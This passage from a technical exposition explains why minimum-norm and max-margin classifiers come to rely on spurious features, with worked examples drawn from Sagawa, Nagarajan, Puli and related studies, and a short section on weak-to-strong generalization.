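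This weakness of exact fitting is striking because it appears in the range where the minimum-norm rule is known to be optimal for regression. It does not show that averaging is the best possible method, because Wu and Sahai leave open how many classes any classifier could handle in this model.

### When the limit applies to the max-margin classifier

The theorem covers the minimum-norm interpolator, whereas training on cross-entropy leads towards the max-margin classifier, also called the support vector machine. The limit carries over if the two coincide. Wang and colleagues proved a sufficient condition for this, which Subramanian and colleagues translated into the exponents of the bi-level model:

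t < (q + r − 1)/2.

For the two classifiers to coincide, d must be well above λ × n × k², where k is the number of classes. The factor k² comes from the centred labels. The classifiers coincide if a certain product involving the label and the inverse Gram matrix is positive for every example and class. As k grows, the centred target for a wrong class, −1/k, gets closer to zero, so a smaller overlap between training examples can make this product negative.

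Wang and colleagues tested the k² factor in simulations with 1,000 equally scaled features, 10 to 100 examples and three to six classes. They measured the fraction of examples that the max-margin classifier fitted exactly. The curves for different numbers of classes coincided when plotted against k²n·log(kn)/d, which suggests that the factor is real and not just a product of the proof.

Strong favouring makes classification easier but the coincidence of the classifiers harder to guarantee. In the running example with q = 0.8, the guarantee covers about four classes, while the interpolator's limit is about 40. With q = 0.95, the guarantee covers about eight, which is above the interpolator's limit. If q + r is below 1, there is no guarantee when the number of classes grows.

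Something similar happens when each class forms a Gaussian cloud around its own centre. Wang and colleagues' guarantee then requires the centres not to be too far apart. In simulations, as the distance between centres grew, the max-margin classifier fitted fewer examples exactly.

The condition is sufficient but has not been proved necessary, so the max-margin classifier may still coincide with the interpolator outside the guaranteed range. It may also differ and perform better or worse. Subramanian and colleagues leave open whether the max-margin classifier fails where the interpolator does. The theorem therefore does not determine what cross-entropy training would achieve with 20 classes in the running example.

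### Learning from a weaker model's labels

The same analysis can show what happens when the labels come from another model. Researchers at OpenAI used GPT-2, a small language model, to label training data for the much stronger GPT-4. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered most of the performance that correct labels would have given it, but it did less well on harder tasks such as chess puzzles. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a linear version of this experiment with two classes.

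The weak model fits n correctly labelled examples, using a subset of the strong model's features and favouring the true feature less. It then labels m = n^u new examples, and the strong model fits all of these labels exactly, including the wrong ones. The strong model could in principle copy the weak model perfectly, because it has all of the weak model's features.

Even so, Wu and Sahai proved that the strong model's error can tend to 0 while the weak model's accuracy tends to that of a coin toss. Within the range their theorem covers, this requires

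u > q′ + r′ − min{1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)},

where q′ and r′ are the weak model's exponents. If u is below this value, the strong model also ends up guessing.

For example, suppose n = 10,000, the strong model has the running values p = 2, r = 0.5 and q = 0.8, and the weak model has p′ = 1.8, r′ = 0.5 and q′ = 1. The true feature's λ is 631 for the strong model and 16 for the weak one. The strong model succeeds if u is above 1.1, which is about 25,000 labels. The theorem stops applying at u = 1.3, or about 158,000 labels.

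The strong model succeeds because the weak labels still contain a trace of the true feature, while the weak model's errors are spread over a huge number of features that the strong model does not favour. With enough labels, the trace adds up and the errors mostly average out. This depends on the strong model favouring the true feature more than the weak model does, so a model with the same exponents as the weak model cannot improve on it in this way.

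In Wu and Sahai's simulations with n = 50, the weak model was close to guessing, and the strong model's accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels rather than jumping sharply as in the theorem.

Wu and Sahai proved a similar result for multilabel problems, where an example can belong to several classes at once. They expect it to hold for ordinary multiclass problems too, but have not proved it. The main difficulty with having many classes is that, with one-hot labels, each of the k classes receives positive labels from only about 1/k of the data. Multilabels avoid this by giving a separate yes or no for every class. Wu and Sahai argue that a strong model can therefore succeed with a weak model's multilabels in some cases where it would fail with the same number of correct one-hot labels.

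### Assumptions behind the threshold

The theorem assumes Gaussian features, two levels of feature weight and error-free labels. Wu and Sahai think that similar results would hold for some other distributions whose extreme values are as rare as in a Gaussian. They use the Gaussian assumption mainly to ensure that the largest class feature usually exceeds the second largest by enough. They also expect that small differences among the weights of favoured features that do not define a class would change only constants. A gradual decline in the weights of the unfavoured features would probably act like a change in p.

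The assumption that class features have equal weights is harder to relax. If labels depended on the scaled values, a class whose feature had a slightly larger weight would be chosen as the label too often. With 1,000 classes, a weight 10% above the others would make a class more than twice as common as each of the others, and this imbalance would grow as a power of k. The other classes would have fewer than n/k examples each, so a single threshold could no longer apply to every class. Wu and Sahai expect the resulting conditions to be much messier.

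The model also assumes that each class corresponds to exactly one favoured feature. In their work on weak labels, Wu and Sahai argue that the sharp change from guessing to near-perfect accuracy essentially depends on this alignment. Real patterns rarely match the directions in which the data vary most so closely, so Wu and Sahai expect the error to move between intermediate levels instead.

Finally, training and test examples come from the same distribution, and the favoured features that do not define a class are independent of the labels. These features can match a class only by chance, and enough examples per class will remove the match. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training distribution itself, so more examples from the same distribution do not help.

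## When the spurious feature is cheaper to use

A classifier that relies on a spurious feature can still fit every training label by memorising the exceptions, but this increases its norm. A classifier that relies on a noisy core feature has exceptions to memorise too. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues compared the norm each approach requires and showed that relying on the spurious feature can require less, even when its scale is no larger than the core feature's.

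Their model has two labels, +1 and −1, and three kinds of feature:

- The core feature equals the label plus Gaussian noise with variance σ²_core.
- The spurious feature equals an attribute such as the background, also coded +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ²_spu. The attribute agrees with the label in the majority group and disagrees in the minority group.
- N noise features take random values unrelated to the label or the attribute. Each has variance σ²_noise/N, so their total variance stays the same however many there are.

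In the case of interest, the core feature is noisy, the spurious feature is much less noisy, and N is far larger than the number of training examples, n. Both features carry a signal of size 1, so the core feature's extra noise gives it the larger variance. A preference for high-variance directions therefore cannot explain why the classifier relies more on the spurious feature.

### The cost of memorising one example

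With enough noise features, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly orthogonal. A classifier can therefore memorise an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its coefficients. This changes the example's score but hardly affects the score of any other example, in training or at test time.

Adding α times an example's noise to a weight vector changes the example's score by ασ²_noise and adds α²σ²_noise to the squared norm. Changing the score by s therefore adds s²/σ²_noise to the squared norm. In effect, each example has a private feature with λ = σ²_noise. The increases in squared norm from memorising different examples add up, because their noise hardly overlaps.

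Suppose a classifier has a coefficient of 1 on the spurious feature and 0 on the core feature, and the spurious feature is free of noise. Every majority example then has a margin of 1, as required. Every minority example has a margin of −1 and needs a correction of 2, which adds 4/σ²_noise. The squared norm is

1 + 4n_min/σ²_noise,

where n_min is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear in it.

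The core feature alone does not fit every example in either group. With σ²_core = 1, it has the wrong sign in 16% of examples, and in others it has the right sign but is too small. A larger coefficient would fix the small values but make those with the wrong sign worse. A classifier that uses only the core feature must therefore memorise a constant fraction of all n examples, so its squared norm grows in proportion to n.

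Sagawa and colleagues constructed a classifier that ignores the core feature and, allowing for slight noise in the spurious feature, has a squared norm of about 1.7 + 6.8n_min/σ²_noise. They also proved that every classifier that ignores the spurious feature has a squared norm of at least a constant times n/σ²_noise. For σ²_core = 1, their proof gives a constant of about 0.15, so using the spurious feature instead of the core feature is guaranteed to allow a smaller norm once the minority makes up less than about 2% of the data.

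### An illustration with 1,000 examples

Suppose there are 950 majority and 50 minority examples, and σ²_noise = 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the core feature equals the label in 80% of each group and its opposite in the other 20%. The spurious feature is then wrong in 50 examples and the core feature in 200.

| Classifier | Spurious coefficient | Core coefficient | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
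| Spurious feature only, coefficient 1 | 1 | 0 | 201 |
| Core feature only, coefficient 1 | 0 | 1 | 801 |
| Spurious feature only, best coefficient | 0.90 | 0 | 191 |
| Core feature only, best coefficient | 0 | 0.60 | 640 |
| Max-margin classifier | 0.81 | 0.16 | 172 |

The best coefficients are below 1 because correcting every example slightly reduces the large corrections enough to lower the overall norm. The max-margin classifier uses both features, as the minimum-norm rule usually does, but relies mostly on the spurious one.

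A new minority example with label +1 and a correct core feature scores 0.16 − 0.81 = −0.65, so it is misclassified. The noise that the classifier memorised belongs to other examples and barely affects this score. The classifier therefore fits all 50 minority examples in training but misclassifies every new one. It would favour the core feature if the minority made up more than 20% of the data, because the spurious feature would then be wrong more often than the core feature.

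### The theorem and its conditions

The max-margin classifier can mix features in any proportion, so comparing two extreme classifiers does not determine its error. Sagawa and colleagues' theorem covers every mixture. Under the conditions below, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. The right-hand column gives each condition's values for the smallest dataset that satisfies them all.

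| Condition | Smallest dataset |
|---|---|
| Majority share at least 1 − 1/2001 | One minority example in 2,001 |
| n_min at least 100 | 200,100 examples in total |
| σ²_core at least 1 | Core feature has the wrong sign at least 16% of the time |
| σ²_spu at most 1/(16 log(100n_maj)) | At most 0.0037 |
| σ²_noise at most n_maj/600² | At most 0.56 |
| N above some value N₀ | Depends on the dataset |

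The proof starts from the classifier that uses only the spurious feature. The max-margin classifier cannot have a larger norm than this one, so it can apply corrections above 0.9 to at most one majority example in 200. Because the core feature is so noisy, this requires a spurious coefficient that is large compared with the core coefficient. In the minority group, the same spurious coefficient pushes scores in the wrong direction, and the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of new examples.

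For comparison, the theorem also covers a classifier with no noise features, which cannot memorise any examples, including those that break the spurious correlation. Its training loss is weighted so that the majority and minority count equally. For σ²_core = 1, a spurious feature without noise and the same majority share of 1 − 1/2001, the worst-group error is below 1/4 as the number of examples grows. The best coefficients under the weighted loss are 2 for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one, because the weights remove the correlation between the spurious feature and the label.

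These conditions are extreme. A dataset the size of Waterbirds with the theorem's majority share would have two minority photographs instead of 240. The proof also requires the overlap between any two examples' noise to be below σ²_noise/n⁶, which takes more than n¹² noise features, or over 10⁶³ for the smallest dataset in the table. The theorem shows that the effect exists, but its thresholds give little indication of when it begins. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, the effect appeared with 3,000 examples and a majority share of 90%.

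### The experiments of 2020

Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of model size on two image datasets, using the same weighting by group. One was CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The task was to tell blond from non-blond hair, and gender was the spurious feature, because few of the blond people in the training data are men. The researchers trained 10-layer image networks with widths from 1 to 96 on this dataset. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As the width grew, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%.

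For Waterbirds, they passed the photographs through a fixed, pretrained network, computed up to 10,000 random combinations of its outputs and trained a linear classifier on them. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features that made some training errors. Among the models large enough to fit the training data exactly, the lowest was 42.4%. On both datasets, average test error fell as the models grew.

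Larger models had higher worst-group error only with weighted training. With the ordinary average loss, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every size. Weighting reduced this error in small models, but large models lost most of that benefit. The average-loss results fit the theoretical model, in which the core feature is noisy and the spurious feature provides extra information about the training labels. Using the spurious feature therefore helps even a small classifier fit those labels, unless the weights cancel the correlation.

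### Why discarding data works when extra weight does not

Example weights matter when a model has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others. An overparameterised model can drive the loss on every example towards zero, and training approaches the max-margin classifier with or without weights. That classifier must have a margin of at least 1 on every example, regardless of the example's weight. Weights also don't change the minimum-norm interpolator, because a classifier that fits every label has zero squared error under any weighting.

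In the 1,000-example illustration, giving each minority example 19 times the weight balances the groups. This is equivalent to adding 18 copies of each one. The copies have the same noise as the original, so the correction that fits the original also fits them, and the squared norms in the first two rows of the table remain 201 and 801.

By contrast, discarding 900 majority examples, which leaves 50 in each group, favours the core feature. The spurious classifier still has to memorise 50 examples, so its squared norm stays at 201. The core classifier has to memorise 20 examples instead of 200, so its squared norm falls from 801 to 81. The max-margin classifier for the remaining data has a coefficient of 0.59 on the core feature and zero on the spurious one, and its error is 20% in both groups. Collecting 900 new minority examples would also favour the core feature, because each would have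 its own noise, which the spurious classifier would have to memorise.

Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA by cutting every group to the size of the smallest, which kept 3.4% of the training data. Larger networks now did better on both average and worst-group error. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best weighted model. Its average error was 11.1%, similar to the small weighted network's 11.3% but well above the 4.6% that a large network achieved with ordinary training on all the data. The method also requires knowing the group of every training example.

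Weights can still help if training stops short of an exact fit. Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty on large coefficients, which prevents a perfect fit, lowered the worst-group error of large weighted models but raised their average error. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced classes rather than groups, which does not require group labels. On CelebA and a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, giving the smaller class more weight helped at first, but worst-group accuracy eventually became no better than without balancing. They attribute the drop to overfitting the minority group within the smaller class, and report that stopping training at the right time appears to reduce the drop.

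LaBonte and colleagues found that discarding data to balance classes helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, where landbirds are the larger class and only 184 of them appear over water. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of these 184. In CelebA, the scarce group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so balancing discards none of them. Discarding some of the larger class and sampling the smaller one more often did better than either method alone on Waterbirds and the online comments.

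### Majority share, relative noise and sample size

In simulations with 100 noisy core features and 100 cleaner spurious ones, Sagawa and colleagues varied two properties of the data separately. They also varied model size by changing the number of random combinations of these features that the model used. When the majority groups made up 90% of the data, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, the large models did better than all the small ones.

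To isolate the effect of relative noise, the researchers changed the noise in the spurious features and left the core features alone, so the best achievable worst-group error stayed the same. Small models outperformed large ones only when the spurious features were no noisier than the core features. When the researchers removed the spurious signal, the best model was again large. In the 1,000-example illustration, a less noisy core feature has a similar effect. If it were wrong in 2% of examples instead of 20%, the core classifier's squared norm would be 81, while the spurious classifier's would still be 201.

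Experiments on less artificial data support the same conclusion. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that ordinary training tended to give higher accuracy averaged over groups when the spurious correlation was weaker and there was only one minority group. Networks relied almost exclusively on simple spurious features such as watermark opacity, and less on complex ones such as gender. Simplicity is not the same as low noise, though, so this second result supports the role of relative noise only indirectly.

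All of Sagawa and colleagues' simulations used 3,000 examples, so they do not show the effect of changing the total number. According to the norm argument, the total hardly matters if the majority and minority shares stay fixed and the model remains overparameterised. With 10,000 examples instead of 1,000, the squared norm is 2,001 for the spurious classifier and 8,001 for the core classifier, still a ratio of about four. Adding only majority examples does harm, because the core classifier can come to have the larger norm. For the balanced set of 100, this happens after 150 majority examples are added.

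Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied a setting in which more data does reduce reliance on spurious features. They measured this reliance by replacing the core features of an input with unrelated ones and checking whether the model's output still varied with the original label. Ordinary linear regression with more examples than features showed no reliance on average, but heavily overparameterised regression on random non-linear features relied on the spurious features even without an explicit penalty on large coefficients.

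This happens because the overparameterised model makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with a penalty. This hidden penalty is proportional to the number of input features divided by the number of examples, so doubling the data halves it. In one example with 800 input features and 2,000 examples, a common non-linearity produced a hidden penalty of about 0.05, and the model clearly relied on the spurious features. With a nearly linear one, the penalty was about 0.005 and the model barely relied on them.

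The two theories differ on the effect of sample size because they make different assumptions about the core features. In Bombari and Mondelli's model, the spurious features add no information about the label once the core features are known, so with enough data and a weak enough penalty, regression can give them no weight. In Sagawa and colleagues' model, the core feature is only a noisy measurement of the label, so the spurious feature remains informative no matter how many examples there are.

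### Later evidence on model size

Later studies do not support a general rule that larger models do worse on minority groups. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varied the width and depth of image and language networks under ordinary, unweighted training. Larger models never did worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, moving from an 18-layer to a 152-layer pretrained network lowered the worst-group error by about 18%. Networks trained from scratch showed no such gain.

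These results are compatible with the 2020 results, which also showed no harm from size when training examples were not reweighted. However, models can be made larger in different ways. Adding random combinations of fixed features mainly gives a model more room to memorise. A larger pretrained network may also represent the birds better, which would make the core feature less noisy and reduce the norm needed to use it. LaBonte and colleagues likewise found that larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only when combined with a suitable class-balancing method.

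Theoretical results are also mixed. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analysed minimum-norm regression for two groups whose labels depend on the same features through different coefficients. With random non-linear features, enlarging an overparameterised model reduced the minority group's error or left it unchanged. In plain linear regression with little label noise, enlarging the model increased that error.

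In classification simulations, Maity and colleagues found that more features helped the minority when the angle between the two groups' coefficients was below 90 degrees and hurt it when the angle was larger. Sagawa and colleagues' model resembles the harmful case, because the best coefficients for the majority and the minority point in largely opposite directions when the spurious feature is the more informative one.

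A recent simulation gives more direct evidence that memorising plays a role. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* uses the same model with a spurious feature five times as large and tests it on data without the spurious correlation. Ordinary logistic regression became less accurate as the number of noise features per training example grew, and whitening reduced this drop in accuracy. Both informative features had the same low noise before scaling, so the spurious feature's advantage here came from its size.

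*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest survey of model size, covering 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It tested a different kind of classifier, which labels an image by finding the closest text description, without any training on the task. The rank correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA but only 0.05 on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object can be misleading.

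Larger models are often trained on better data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger ones had slightly lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA, by 0.6 percentage points on average. On UrbanCars the average drop was 4.2 points, but accuracy rose in about half of the comparisons. The amount of training data was a better predictor than size on both datasets, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.41. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size, although these averages cover different sets of models. None of the 194 models had fitted the labels of either test, so the difficulty of memorising exceptions cannot explain the differences between them.

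## Why a perfectly reliable feature can still lose

In Sagawa and colleagues' model, the core feature is noisy, so the spurious feature provides extra information about the label. That cannot explain why classifiers rely on the background in Waterbirds, where the bird alone determines the label. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) therefore studies tasks in which the core features alone can classify every example correctly. It also excludes other complications. For instance, the spurious feature takes only two values, +B and −B, and is independent of the core features within each class.

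In the simplest such task, the core feature equals the label. A single minority example is enough to make the max-margin classifier put no weight on the spurious feature, whatever its scale, as with exact fits in the earlier two-feature example. Any contribution from the spurious feature would lower the minority margins, and the weight on the core feature would have to grow to compensate, which would increase the norm. Something else must explain why classifiers trained on real data use the spurious feature.

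### Separating more examples takes a larger norm

Real core features are more complicated than a single number. Nagarajan and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 50,000 random features of handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9. The norm needed to give every training example a margin of at least 1 grew with the number of examples. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that this happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

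Let N_all be the norm needed to separate all the training examples with only the core features, and N_min the norm needed to separate only the minority examples with those features. N_min is usually much smaller because there are fewer minority examples. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew.

Because of the gap between N_all and N_min, using the spurious feature can reduce the classifier's norm. Suppose B = 1 and the spurious feature has a coefficient of 1, which gives majority examples a margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of −1. Adding twice the classifier that separates the minority, which has norm N_min, raises the minority margins to at least 1. If this addition does not reduce the majority margins, the combined classifier has squared norm 1 + 4N_min², compared with N_all² for the core features alone. With N_all = 10 and N_min = 2, the squared norm is 17 instead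 of 100.

The theorem bounds the max-margin classifier's spurious coefficient w in terms of the ratio r = N_min/N_all. For B = 1, and leaving out small correction terms,

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

The weight w must be large when the minority is much easier to separate than the whole dataset, and small when the minority is nearly as hard to separate. At r = 0.01, w is at least 0.8, so reversing the spurious feature lowers an example's score for the right class by at least 1.6. At r = 0.9, w is at most 0.11. The bounds are loose between these extremes, and the lower bound fails if the spurious feature's scale is too small.

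The effect can occur even when there are fewer features than examples. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a max-margin classifier to predict obesity from 20 features describing a person's body and habits. They selected the training data so that use of public transport agreed with the label in 581 cases and disagreed in 10. The classifier was 99.5% accurate on test cases where transport use agreed with the label, but only 57.2% accurate where it disagreed. Before this selection, a max-margin classifier had made no test errors.

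The spurious feature can also be hard to see. In another experiment, they tinted almost all of 18,000 training photographs of cats and dogs blue and about 20 green, regardless of the animal. A network's accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more when all the test photographs were green. They attribute the drop to the difference between the two colour channels, which contains a copy of the photograph whose sign depends on the tint. A rule based on this difference works for blue photographs and gives the opposite answer for green ones.

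### Training that stops before it converges

Gradient descent can rely on the spurious feature even when the max-margin classifier does not. In the simplest task, with B = 1 and an exponential loss, Nagarajan and colleagues solved for the coefficients at every training time t. If p is the majority's share of the data, they are:

core: ½[ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

spurious: ½[ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

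The spurious coefficient rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), about 1.1 for a 90% majority. The core coefficient keeps growing, but only logarithmically. The table gives the spurious coefficient divided by the core coefficient.

| Training time t | 60% majority | 90% majority | 99% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

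The reliance starts in the first steps, when all examples have about the same loss and the gradient therefore follows the average correlation between each feature and the label. As the margins grow, the gradients shrink, and later steps take extremely long to outweigh the early ones. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. For the wider class of tasks, they proved that the spurious feature's relative contribution shrinks at a rate of 1/ln t, and that it shrinks more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

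In the simplest task, the core coefficient is always larger than the spurious one, so reversing the spurious feature does not cause errors unless its scale also grows enough. With a 90% majority and t = 10,000, a reversed spurious feature at eight times its training size would change the prediction.

To test the statistical skew separately in neural networks, the researchers used duplicate examples, which change the average gradient but not the max-margin classifier. They made two versions of each of 30,000 digit images, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then copied agreeing versions until these outnumbered the others ten to one. A network trained on this set was more sensitive to changes in the spurious feature than one trained without the extra copies. A similar experiment with ten classes of photographs gave the same result, although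 the network trained without the extra copies was also somewhat sensitive in that case.

Sampling minority examples more often removes the statistical skew, because it balances the early gradients, but it leaves the geometric skew in place.

### When noise makes up for the spurious feature's errors

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, added noise features to a setting where the core feature equals the label. Their main simulation had a spurious feature with a feature weight of 10, a core feature with a weight of 1, and 298 noise features. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 examples in which the spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model classified all the training examples correctly. On new data, it was about 90% accurate for the majority group but only about 30% for the minority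 group.

A smaller dataset shows how noise can lead the max-margin classifier away from a perfect core feature. The table lists four examples. Every feature is multiplied by the label, so a positive value supports the right class. The single noise feature represents many small ones that together identify the minority example.

| Example | Spurious | Core | Noise | Max-margin classifier's margin | Exact fit's margin |
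|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.34 | 1 |
| Majority | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 | 1 |
| Majority | 10 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minority | −10 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The max-margin classifier has coefficients of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.34 on the three features. Its squared norm is 0.15, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the core feature. The spurious feature contributes 1.19 to the score and the core feature only 0.15, so a new minority example without the helpful noise scores −1.03 and is misclassified.

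Puli and colleagues proved that the spurious feature contributes more than the core feature, with high probability, under three conditions on the number of examples n, the number of minority examples k and the number of features d:

- The minority makes up less than a tenth of the data.
- d is at least a constant times k log(3n).
- B is larger than a constant times √(d/k).

The classifier is then right at most half the time on new minority examples. The proof compares norms. A classifier that uses the spurious feature and memorises the minority examples through noise has a squared norm of about 1/B² + 4k/d, where k is the number of minority examples and d is the number of features. With B = 10, k = 10 and d = 10,000, this is 0.014.

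In principle, the theorem also covers models with fewer features than examples. But the proof uses a constant of over five million in the theorem's second condition, so such a model would need more than 100 million training examples even with a single minority example.

The simulation is far outside the theorem's range. With 300 features and about 100 minority examples, the rough formula gives a squared norm of 1.3, which is larger than the squared norm for the core feature alone. Puli and colleagues attribute the simulated failure to the max-margin preference. Unfinished training may also have contributed, even though the training loss was close to zero.

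### Giving every example the same margin

In the small dataset, the max-margin classifier has unequal margins. The noise that corrects the minority example also raises some majority margins and lowers others, and the spurious feature lifts all the majority margins to at least 1. If all four margins had to be equal, the first three examples would force the noise coefficient to zero, and the minority example would then force the spurious coefficient to zero, leaving only the core feature.

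Puli and colleagues proved that when their task has fewer features than examples, any classifier with the same positive margin on every example relies on the core feature alone, with probability 1. With more features than examples, many classifiers have equal margins, and some of them use the spurious feature.

Four "margin control" losses are meant to encourage equal margins. Each loss falls as an example's margin grows to a certain point, then rises beyond it. One treats a margin above a threshold u as if it were the same distance below u, so with u = 1 a margin of 3 has the same loss as a margin of −1. Another, spectral decoupling, comes from earlier work and adds a penalty on the squared score. In the simulated task, these losses led to nearly perfect test accuracy.

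They also trained neural networks with these losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and the dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of these networks with that of ordinary training and of two methods that first train one model to guess the groups and then use its guesses to train a second. In each cell, the first figure is for settings chosen with group labels in the validation data, and the second is for settings chosen with class labels only.

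| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% / 67.8% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 68.8% / 61.4% |
| Margin control, range of four losses | 79.4–82.8% / 70.3–76.7% | 75.9–80.5% / 74.5–78.7% | 67.8–69.9% / 65.6–67.8% |

Margin control did better than ordinary training in every comparison, and its advantage over the two-stage methods was clearest without group labels. But each figure averages only two runs, and on CelebA the results of ordinary training varied widely between runs. The networks were also overparameterised, so the theorem about equal margins does not apply to them. The results support limiting large margins as a practical method, but they do not show that the networks came to rely only on core features.

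Ordinary training can have a similar effect with the right settings. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and the penalty on large coefficients improved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep the margins from growing.

### Exact fitting with more features than examples

The minimum-norm interpolator gives every training example a margin of 1. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* proves that this interpolator is also the max-margin classifier when the data are whitened, there are more features than examples, and the two classes are equally common.

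Whitening equalises the variances of the training data, so a classifier's squared norm becomes proportional to the sum of its squared scores on the training examples. With labels of +1 and −1, each squared score is also a squared margin. The max-margin classifier must keep every margin at 1 or above, so this sum is smallest when every margin is exactly 1. With more features than examples, such a solution exists. Converted back to the original centred data, it is

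f = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)†y,

which is the minimum-norm interpolator. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which replaces the usual inverse because centred examples add up to zero and so are not independent.

The paper derives what this interpolator learns in its low-noise version of Sagawa and colleagues' model. In the limit of many examples, the interpolator's coefficients on these two features match those from an ordinary least-squares regression of the label on both. In that limit, with the values from the paper's simulation, including a majority share of 90%, the core feature contributes 0.97 and the spurious feature 0.02. With the simulation's actual 1,000 examples and 2,000 noise features, the same formulas give about 0.64 and 0.28. Ordinary logistic regression relied more on the spurious feature than logistic regression on whitened data did, but the whitening used a smoothed covariance estimate, so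 it does not reproduce the interpolator exactly.

An exact fit leads to least squares because it has to use the noise features to correct every deviation from the label, whether the score is too high or too low. The core feature leaves smaller deviations, so relying on it keeps the corrections small. The max-margin classifier only has to correct scores that are too low, so it can leave large margins uncorrected on majority examples, where the core and spurious features both raise the score.

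Exact fitting protects against the spurious feature only when memorising the minority examples requires a large norm. In the theorem, the total variance of the noise features stays fixed while the number of minority examples grows, so the required norm keeps growing. This also applies to the max-margin classifier, so the theorem alone does not prove that the two rules differ.

When memorising an example adds little to the norm, both the minimum-norm interpolator and the max-margin classifier can rely mainly on the spurious feature. Suppose there are 990 majority and 10 minority examples, the core feature equals the label, B = 10, and each example has a private noise feature with λ = 10,000. In the interpolator, the spurious feature contributes 0.88 to the score and the core feature contributes 0.01, so a new minority example scores −0.87. Without the noise features, every training example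 would score below 1 for its correct class. There are therefore no excess margins for the interpolator to reduce, and the max-margin classifier coincides with it.

Exact fitting also has its own weakness when noise features only slightly outnumber examples. In the simulated model, the limiting formulas give a contamination from noise features of about 0.1 when there are twice as many noise features as examples. When there are only 1% more noise features than examples, the contamination rises to about 1, which is as large as the core feature's signal.

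### Which minimum-norm rule each result describes

Claims about "minimum-norm learners" can refer to either rule, but several of the results hold for only one of them.

| Result | Minimum-norm interpolator | Max-margin classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions from favoured features add less to the norm | Yes | Yes |
| The limit on the number of classes in the bi-level model | Proved | Follows only where the two coincide |
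| The geometric-skew bounds on the spurious coefficient | Follow only where the two coincide | Proved |
| The spurious feature can outweigh a core feature that equals the label, with fewer features than examples | No, in Puli and colleagues' task | Yes |
| The same, with many more features than examples | Yes, if memorising is cheap | Yes |

The "no" in the fourth row depends on the core feature having the same size in every example. If its size varies, the core feature alone cannot reproduce labels of +1 and −1 exactly, and an exact fit may need other features, including spurious ones. With the max-margin classifier, the size can vary as long as every margin is at least 1.

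The statistical skew applies to logistic or exponential-loss training that stops early, not to either rule itself. It can make a classifier rely on a spurious feature that the max-margin classifier would ignore.

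## Spurious features shared between classes

In a two-class task such as Waterbirds, a misleading background can only push the prediction towards one class or the other. With many classes, a spurious feature can be common in one class, rare in another and absent from the rest. Most evidence on this comes from ImageNet, which has about 1,300 training photographs for each of its 1,000 classes.

### Class extensions and shared features

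*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a spurious feature harmful if its presence alone makes a classifier predict a class whose object is not in the picture.

In a spurious class extension, the classifier predicts a class for pictures that contain only the spurious feature. Networks trained on ImageNet label a hummingbird feeder "hummingbird" even when no bird is present. Test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because feeders in ImageNet appear with hummingbirds.

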